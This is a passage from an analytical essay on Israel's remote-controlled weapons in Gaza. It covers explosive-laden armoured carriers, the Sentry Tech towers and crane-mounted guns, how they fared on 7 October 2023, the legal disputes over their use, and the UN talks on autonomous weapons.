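The civil defence and Euro-Med's field team had to rely on what people saw and heard, often at night and in districts that most residents had left. Mahmoud Bassal, the civil defence spokesman, told Mohanna that his service recognises a carrier by its very loud explosion and large red flames. These are reasonable clues, but they would not reliably distinguish a carrier from a container of explosives placed by a bulldozer. Even so, the Israeli figure is, if anything, higher than the Palestinian ones. The evidence suggests hundreds of detonations in total.

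Euro-Med's figures for explosives and damage are weaker. It reported that the 120 vehicles carried 840 tons of explosives, which is exactly seven tons each, the highest load it mentions. Reuters' experts estimated one to three tons per vehicle, which would make the total 120 to 360 tons. Euro-Med also appears to have reached its figure of 300 homes a day by multiplying 15 vehicles by an estimated 20 housing units each, and that estimate includes units that were only partly destroyed.

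Nobody seems to have counted the people these explosions killed. Ramy Abdu, Euro-Med's director, told Mohanna that families had died inside their houses without seeing the vehicle nearby.

### Why the army used them

The army's main explanation is that Hamas had booby-trapped the buildings. Netanyahu (2025) said in *Press Conference for the International Media on the Future of Gaza* that the army places old carriers with tons of explosives, and that detonating them sets off the traps. He first said militants had rigged "just about every single building", then corrected himself to "not every single building, but a lot of them". Reuters quoted only the first statement. Engineering officers told The Jerusalem Post that the blasts also destroy surveillance equipment, kill squads hiding nearby, and let troops advance faster and more safely.

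According to Army Radio, the army estimates that the carriers neutralised thousands of explosive devices and saved many soldiers. The army has not published a breakdown. Hazem Qassem, a Hamas spokesman, told Le Poidevin and colleagues at Reuters that Hamas had not booby-trapped buildings and could not have done so on the scale Israel alleged. The denial is hard to accept in full, since even +972 Magazine, which is very critical of the army, attributes some of the destruction to devices that militants planted in buildings. The Jerusalem Post's version of the Reuters story adds that army footage often shows secondary explosions, but it attributes these to stored munitions, which would not show that the buildings were booby-trapped.

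One of Reuters' Israeli security sources gave another reason, a shortage of heavy bombs and bulldozers. After October 2023 the Biden administration sent Israel thousands of 2,000-pound bombs, but it later held up one shipment because of the bombs' effect in crowded areas, according to Business Recorder (2025). In November 2024 it also paused sales of D9 bulldozers because the army was using them to raze homes. The source said Israel rationed its bombs and relied more on carriers.

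The dates only partly support this. Donald Trump lifted both restrictions in January 2025. The bombs arrived in mid-February, according to DW's *Israel receives Trump-approved bombs shipment* (2025), and dozens of D9s followed in July, according to Ynet's *'Largest logistics operation in history'*. The Times of Israel's *IDF receives bulldozer shipment from US* reported that those bulldozers still needed armour when they landed, so some may not have been ready for Gaza City. But heavy bombs had been arriving again for six months by then. The shortages therefore explain the army's wider adoption of the carriers better than they explain the peak that autumn.

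Cost probably mattered as well. Soldiers told Kubovich that the carrier had become "the cheaper alternative" to an air strike. In May 2025 Israel offered some of its M113s for sale abroad but later cancelled the tender. The security source who described the rationing of bombs said the cancellation freed vehicles for conversion.

### The legal dispute

Under the law of war, an army may not attack a house, which is a civilian object, unless the house makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Afonso Seixas Nunes, a law professor at Saint Louis University, told Le Poidevin and colleagues that buildings in Gaza could become targets if Israel had evidence that Hamas was using them for military advantage. The army has to apply this test to each building, so finding a bomb in one house does not justify attacking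 the others on the street.

Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The army must also take precautions, such as warning residents and choosing a less destructive method if one is feasible. If one house in an evacuated row of six contains a bomb and a carrier flattens all six, the evacuation greatly reduces the expected deaths, but the army still has to justify destroying the other five homes.

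A separate rule protects property that an army has in its power. Destroying it is a crime unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it, the Israeli human rights lawyer Michael Sfard told +972 Magazine. In UN Geneva's *Gaza buffer zone possible war crime* (2024), Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, applied this rule to the strip of land Israel was clearing along the border. He said demolition for "general security purposes" did not appear to fit the narrow exception for military operations. Extensive destruction that is unlawful, wanton and not justified by military necessity is a grave breach of the Fourth Geneva Convention.

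The main disagreement is therefore about military necessity. Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN human rights office for the Palestinian territories, told Reuters that the possibility of booby traps in some buildings could not justify mass destruction. He said the demolitions could amount to wanton destruction if they were not militarily necessary. His office had used stronger language during the offensive, when it called on Israel to end "the wanton destruction of Gaza City" (UN Human Rights Office, 2025). It said the destruction appeared to aim at a permanent demographic shift. It added that Palestinian groups must not deliberately place military objectives among civilians, but that Israel would still be bound by its own duties if they did.

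The army told Reuters that it uses engineering equipment only for "essential operational purposes", reviews targets before attacking and chooses munitions that limit damage to civilians. Reuters asked for evidence that Hamas had used the buildings, but the army did not provide it. The military historian Danny Orbach defended the demolitions more broadly, arguing that tunnels and booby traps had made them necessary. Hamas says the aim was to drive residents out, which Israel denies.

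Some Israeli testimony supports Hamas on this point. Yotam, a deputy company commander who served in Gaza, told +972 Magazine that soldiers used such explosives mainly to bring down buildings, and that part of the "ideological mission" was to make areas unusable. Netanyahu reportedly told a parliamentary committee in May 2025 that Israel was destroying more and more homes so that Gazans would have "nowhere to return to". The army told the magazine that it has no policy of destroying buildings as such. Another soldier, A., said some blasts had relatively operational goals, such as clearing a path or an area with a suspected bomb. Both soldiers described events before the Gaza City offensive, so their accounts do not show the purpose of any particular explosion there.

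The army's justification that it needs to protect advancing soldiers is much weaker where its troops already hold the ground. Amnesty International's *Israel's systematic destruction of high-rise buildings must be investigated as war crimes* (2026) reported that demolitions had continued since the ceasefire in areas under full Israeli control, from which Israel bars Palestinians.

### Is remote control the problem?

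Most of these objections would apply equally to a bomb dropped from an aircraft. If the army had no good reason to destroy a street, the method makes little legal difference, and a blast of a given size does the same damage to neighbouring houses whether the explosives were driven in or dropped.

Euro-Med argues that the carriers are illegal in themselves because they are inherently indiscriminate, which is difficult to establish. The law bans a weapon as indiscriminate if an army cannot aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. Soldiers can drive a carrier to a chosen spot, and in open country they could use one against a bunker with nobody else nearby. The two international law scholars whom Reuters consulted made the more limited criticism that using such large charges in dense residential areas may have broken the law.

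Remote control affects what soldiers know about the people inside a building. When they lay charges by hand, they have to enter it. H., a reservist who ran a battalion's operations room, told +972 Magazine that before a demolition a company commander would check for hostages, and that soldiers told any Palestinians still inside to leave. With a carrier, no one has to go in. Its operator may have pictures from the vehicle or a drone, but neither would reliably show a family in a back room. Air strikes have the same weakness, so carriers are worse in this respect than hand-laid charges but not clearly worse than bombs.

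The carriers could have one advantage over bombs, since an operator can stop a slow vehicle, wait, or call it back if somebody appears, whereas a pilot has very little time to change anything once a bomb is falling. The army has not published any rules requiring operators to look for civilians before detonation.

A carrier can also break down or lose its radio link on the way, leaving tons of explosives in a street. Euro-Med reported that photographs from late May 2024 showed two vehicles, still loaded with explosives, in the centre of the Jabalia camp.

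## Arguments for and against guarding a border with remote weapons

No published account describes a Jaguar shooting anyone, and the bulldozers and explosive carriers mainly destroy buildings. Apart from drone fire, the documented remote shooting at people on the Gaza boundary has come from fixed guns. The best known are in the Sentry Tech towers, which the army calls See-Shoot. The state-owned Israeli arms maker Rafael builds the towers, and the army has used them along the fence since about 2008.

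### The Sentry Tech towers

After Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, the army wanted to guard the fence without sending patrols into ambushes. Gabi Ashkenazi, then the outgoing deputy chief of staff, said in an interview before the withdrawal that the army would lack depth, meaning ground in which to stop an attacker, but would make up for it with time gained from pictures sent instantly over a network. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* relays the interview and describes a remote weapon station in a pillbox with folding shields and a fibre-optic link to its operator.

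StrategyPage (2010) reports that when sensors detect an intruder, a soldier in a control centre opens the top of the tower, raises the gun and aims it through a magnifying camera that works at night. It gives the range as 2,000 metres for a 12.7 mm machine gun and 800 metres for a 7.62 mm one, and says that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole border. Only the heavier gun could do this, since 17 of the lighter ones would cover about 27 km of a boundary more than 50 km long. Cook (2010) wrote in *Remote-controlled killing* that the towers stood every few hundred metres and that the operators, mostly young women, used a joystick like a PlayStation's.

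The original plan was to eventually build a "closed-loop" system that would need no human intervention, according to a Defense News article by Barbara Opall-Rome quoted on Norman Finkelstein's website. Until the army trusted the system's sensors and had trained its operators, a commander would have to approve each shot. Defense Industry Daily also wrote that a human had to activate and fire the gun "for now".

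There is no good evidence that the army ever let the guns fire without a human decision. Rubin and Morris wrote in *How Hamas broke through Israel’s border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* that the towers relied partly on automation and partly on remote control, but did not specify which functions were automatic. The army's inquiries into that day describe operators choosing which guns to use and firing them.

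StrategyPage says the towers had killed "dozens" of Palestinian terrorists by March 2010. It gives no source and does not explain how anyone established who the dead were.

### The guns on cranes

Reports of another type of fixed gun appeared in June 2026. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026) said that the army had put cranes with machine guns at 23 places on the Israeli-held side of the yellow line. Tamer Nahed, a journalist in Gaza, wrote that the cranes were about 30 metres tall and went up around the middle of the month. The army may already have been using similar guns, since TRT World carried a report of metal towers with machine guns near the line.

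UNICEF spokesman James Elder said on 19 June that a crane-mounted gun had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest that week while she was in her tent. UNICEF's *Geneva Palais Briefing* (2026) lists her as wounded but does not explain how the agency identified the weapon. Nahed claimed that the cranes had killed three people within days, including a five-year-old girl, according to The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026).

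The Palestinian Centre's own cases are less certain. It reported that gunfire killed two men in parts of Gaza City exposed to the cranes, but said that in one case the bullet came from an unidentified source. The fire reportedly came from areas with both cranes and ordinary army positions. A machine-gun bullet can also kill well beyond the distance at which an operator can aim, so a death far from the line does not show that anyone targeted the victim.

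It is only partly known who fires these guns. The Palestinian Centre says that "some" of the guns on the army's watchtowers and cranes are operated remotely. *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) extends this to all 23 cranes, but it relies on the same count and adds no evidence about the operators. An automatic machine gun is one that keeps firing while somebody holds the trigger, so the headline *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (Mohanna and Bigot, 2026) is easy to misread as describing autonomous weapons. Nothing published shows that the guns on the cranes fire autonomously. Neither The New Arab nor Carroll included a reply from the army, which does not seem to have explained publicly who operates the guns or under what orders.

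### The case for remote guarding

The argument for guarding a border this way has four premises:

- Remote guns spare the soldiers who would otherwise patrol.
- Cameras and radar keep watch without getting tired.
- An operator in no danger can afford to wait before shooting.
- A human still decides whether to fire.

If all four hold, remote guns should be safer both for soldiers and for the people who approach them.

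Lieutenant Colonel Kuperstein said the Jaguar "reduces the combat soldier’s friction with the enemy", according to the IDF. This is clearly true for soldiers who no longer have to patrol the fence within range of snipers, but in 2023 many of the operators worked close to Gaza. Hamas fighters overran the Nahal Oz base on 7 October and took seven female observers into the strip, according to Israel National News. A former senior intelligence officer told Rubin and Morris that putting command centres so near the border was a key mistake. The army could fix this by moving the operators farther from the border, provided their link to the guns keeps working.

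Sensors work through the night, but people have to interpret what they show and act on it. Maya Dasiatnik, an observer at Nahal Oz, said she and dozens of colleagues had repeatedly reported suspicious activity before the attack, including people who approached the fence with maps and seemed to study its weak points. The observers and their equipment had detected the activity, but commanders did not act on the warnings.

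The third premise is probably the best argument for remote guns from the point of view of the person being watched. A soldier who thinks a figure in the dark may be about to throw a grenade has to decide within seconds whether to shoot, whereas a remote operator can call out, fire a warning shot or keep looking. But the operator has a reason to wait only if the orders tie shooting to a threat, rather than allowing soldiers to shoot anyone who crosses a line. The operator may also feel pressure to fire early to protect a village or patrol behind the fence.

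An operator can press a button without exercising judgement. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* discusses reports that people checked AI-generated targets for less than a minute, and attributes this to fatigue, pressure to approve many targets and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion. The army says these systems only manage intelligence. They help choose targets for strikes, so the comparison with a border gun is loose. An operator who looks at a live picture at least sees the person. The risk of approval without judgement is greatest with a gun that turns automatically towards whatever a sensor has flagged, as Sentry Tech does according to the Defense News article.

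### The test of 7 October 2023

In the attack, Hamas disabled much of the system within minutes by hitting its separate parts. A remote gun needs power, a camera, a data link and an operator, and stops working without any one of them. A quadcopter dropped an explosive on the generators of a communications tower, and the same type of munition appears to have blown up a machine-gun turret, according to Hamas footage described in C4ISRNET's *Hamas drones helped catch Israel off guard, experts say*. Snipers shot out cameras. The Times of Israel's *Troops recount rockets forced them to hide, blinding the IDF* said that the combination left the border defenceless "instantly". The Middle East Institute pointed out that Hamas turned the advantage of remote operation against Israel, because it could destroy the guns remotely too.

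The scale of the drone attack is disputed. Experts who analysed the footage told Rubin and Morris that more than 100 drones disabled watchtowers, but JNS reported that the army later counted 57. A source told Israel Hayom (2025) that Hamas's suicide drones had not caused significant damage. That could be consistent with the footage if the source meant only drones that crash into their targets, not quadcopters that drop explosives.

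The guns that survived were effective. At Netiv HaAsara, a village a few hundred metres from Gaza, a single See-Shoot operator killed at least ten attackers. The sector had four remote-controlled heavy machine guns but only one working control station, so the operator had to choose which gun to use, according to Ynet's *37 soldiers didn’t stop 3 terrorists from killing 17 civilians*. Assigning one operator to several guns could create the same bottleneck. Elsewhere, a lookout used a remote gun to kill fighters escaping in a stolen Humvee, according to Ynet's *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists*.

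The army's main inquiries put more blame on decisions that commanders made because they trusted the barrier. According to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, the barrier created a false sense of security and led the army to station fewer soldiers behind it. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was an infiltration by about 70 people at two points, but about 5,000 came. No plausible number of machine-gun towers would have stopped them all. A senior officer quoted by The Jerusalem Post said the fence was only meant to delay attackers for 15 minutes, which is useful only if troops are close enough to arrive in that time. The newspaper also reported that cost had led the army to reject proposals to replace outdated machine guns with stronger weapons. The defence ministry replied that the fence met its requirement, which was to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with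 explosives.

No public record seems to describe what happened to the Jaguars that day. The closest is an officer's remark in the same report, originally from the Israeli broadcaster N12, that two robots patrolled the barrier "whenever journalists came" and otherwise did nothing. The officer did not name the model, but the robots may well have been Jaguars, since the army had advertised the Jaguar as part of its "smart and deadly" border. Still, a single anonymous remark does not establish that the Jaguar was only for show.

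### How Israel rebuilt its defences

Israel used more troops to hold ground and widened the empty land in front of the fence. Before the attack, it kept Palestinians about 300 metres from the fence. The army then set out to clear a zone about 1 km deep, according to Egypt Independent. This restored some of the depth that Ashkenazi had hoped to replace with pictures, but it destroyed the homes and farmland there.

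In February 2026 a reporter found a soldier holding a MAG machine gun at a firing slit facing the yellow line (Ynet, *From rubble to trenches*), a job a remote mount could have done. Ynet's *'Hamas is still working. They are entrenching themselves'* describes permanent outposts with dining halls and gyms, where the line runs 150 metres from crowded tents. In July the army confirmed to the Associated Press (2026) that it was building an earth barrier, by then more than 14 miles (23 km) long, in the area of the line.

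*Gaza becomes Israel's testing ground for military robots* (Cohen, 2024) reported that 7 October strengthened doubts about relying on machines, but the army has not given up on them. IAI has since shown commanders a new border system in which a small team would control sensors, radar-carrying drones, armed drones and ground robots. CTech's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system* quoted IAI's chief executive, Boaz Levy, calling it "autonomous" and "highly survivable". Spreading the weapons among moving drones would make them harder to destroy than a row of towers, but they would still depend on communications and on someone to respond. CTech does not mention an order or say whether a person would approve each strike.

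### The case against

Critics of remote guarding also make four claims:

- Distance makes people readier to use force.
- A screen makes it harder to tell who somebody is.
- Responsibility for a shooting becomes unclear.
- Remote control prepares the way for autonomous fire.

Cook makes the first point by comparing See-Shoot to a video game in which the figures are real people. Killing may plausibly feel easier through a joystick, but soldiers at the Gaza boundary have also shot readily in person. A reservist told the Associated Press in May 2026 that teammates had cheered after striking a vehicle near the Israeli-held area and killing everyone in it. No known study compares how often remote operators and soldiers on the spot fire in similar circumstances, so the psychological claim remains unproven for this border.

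As with the driverless bulldozers, the argument is stronger when applied to commanders, who can keep a whole strip of land under fire day and night with few people. Residents near the cranes now avoid rooftops and open areas, according to Mohanna and Bigot. Ordinary outposts can have the same effect, but they need far more people.

Identifying people through a remote weapon's camera is difficult because the camera has a narrow view and does not show intentions. The best counterargument is that soldiers on the spot often do worse. At night, a soldier may see nothing until a person is very close, while a thermal camera shows a figure hundreds of metres away and leaves the operator time to zoom in or ask a colleague. Neither the soldier nor the operator can tell whether someone knows that they have crossed the yellow line. Associated Press' *Israeli troops kill Palestinians for crossing a vague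 ceasefire line* (2026) reported that the line was still unmarked in places in January 2026 and that the director of a Gaza City hospital nearly walked over it by mistake. Clearer markings would help with this more than a better camera.

Responsibility for a shot from a remote gun could fall on the observer who fires, the commander who approves, or the people who designed the sensors and wrote the orders. In principle, this should be easier to sort out than an ordinary shooting, because the system, unlike a rifle, can record the video, the time and the command. But the army holds those recordings. They are useless to a family in Gaza City that doesn't know whether a bullet came from a crane, a tower or a sniper, unless the army releases them or an independent investigator can demand them.

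The "closed-loop" plan for Sentry Tech gives some support to the fear that remote weapons will become autonomous. Once an army has a gun, sensors and a data link, removing the operator is largely a matter of software and orders. Similar guns have also spread. The United States used them in Iraq, South Korea put them on its border with the North, and Israel had installed them in the West Bank by 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). Yet operators were still firing the guns on 7 October, nearly two decades after the first towers, so the shift to autonomy is not inevitable. The Defense Post discussed the Jaguar alongside an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and explicitly excluded remotely piloted drones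 for which people make every targeting decision.

### Policing or war?

Much of this dispute depends on which law applies to a person near the border. Under human rights law, which governs policing, soldiers may use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life from an imminent threat. Under the law of war, they may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger, but may attack a civilian only while that person is taking a direct part in hostilities. If they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

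Suppose an operator sees a man cross the line at night with a bag. If the man is a known Hamas fighter, the law of war allows the operator to shoot. If he is a labourer collecting firewood, shooting him is illegal. Days of Palestine (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called targeting such civilians a war crime "regardless of their proximity to deployment lines". If the operator cannot tell whether the man is a fighter or a civilian, his location alone does not settle whether the operator may shoot.

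In May 2018, Israel's High Court considered rights groups' challenges to the army's rules for the protests at the Gaza fence. The state argued that the protests were part of its armed conflict with Hamas, but that its rules for them drew on policing standards. Those rules allowed soldiers to shoot at the legs of a "main inciter" as a last resort, even if the danger from the crowd was not yet immediate. The court unanimously rejected the petitions and found the rules lawful, but did not rule on individual shootings.

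A UN commission of inquiry reached the opposite conclusion in February 2019. It treated the demonstrations as civilian and applied human rights law, under which being a "main inciter" does not justify live fire. It found that 189 Palestinians had died at the protests in 2018, 183 of them from live ammunition, and that nearly all the shootings it examined were unlawful. Israel dismissed the report as biased. The ruling and the inquiry dealt mainly with snipers at the fence, so they do not show that remote guns cause more deaths. But the disputed rules would also apply to an operator in a control room.

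The same disagreement came up again inside the army in June 2026. *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line* (Green Shaulov, 2026) cites officers who said their orders had been to shoot to kill any adult who crossed the yellow line. They said Brigadier General Liron Batito, commander of the Gaza Division, had replaced those orders with a procedure for arresting suspects that allows, at most, shots at the knees. The change reportedly followed the shooting of a Palestinian on crutches and the killing of two aid truck drivers. A reserve officer called it "the start of a slippery slope" and feared that Hamas would see it as weakness.

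The army denied that the rules had changed and said it had clarified them after problematic incidents. In January a military official had said that when anyone crosses, troops give audible warnings and then fire warning shots. That is hard to reconcile with the reservist's statement in May that the order was to shoot anyone who crossed, though units may have applied the same written rules very differently. According to UN data cited by Days of Palestine, Israeli fire killed 269 people near the line in the first six months of the ceasefire, more than 100 of them children. That is higher than the UN count of around 200 that NPR reported in July, possibly because the two counts define the area differently. The army had acknowledged killing 57 people around the line by mid-January and said that most were militants.

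If the officers are right, the new procedure is a poor fit for remote guns unless soldiers wait nearby to make the arrest. The Defense News article praised See-Shoot for removing the need to send infantry after intruders, but an arrest requires someone to go out to the suspect. A gun on a tower can fire a warning shot, but it cannot search or detain anyone, and a machine gun cannot reliably hit a knee from several hundred metres. Remote guns are therefore much better suited to an order to kill than to a policing procedure.

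### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Israel, a party to the treaty, opposes a new ban. It argues that the existing law of war is sufficient and that autonomy could make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Israel abstained on the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025, Israel, the United States and Russia voted against the next one in committee.

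The treaty's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said its draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. The group works by consensus, so any party can block a text. The draft covers weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. A treaty with that definition would cover the closed-loop version of Sentry Tech, but not the towers and cranes as long as a soldier picks the target and fires.
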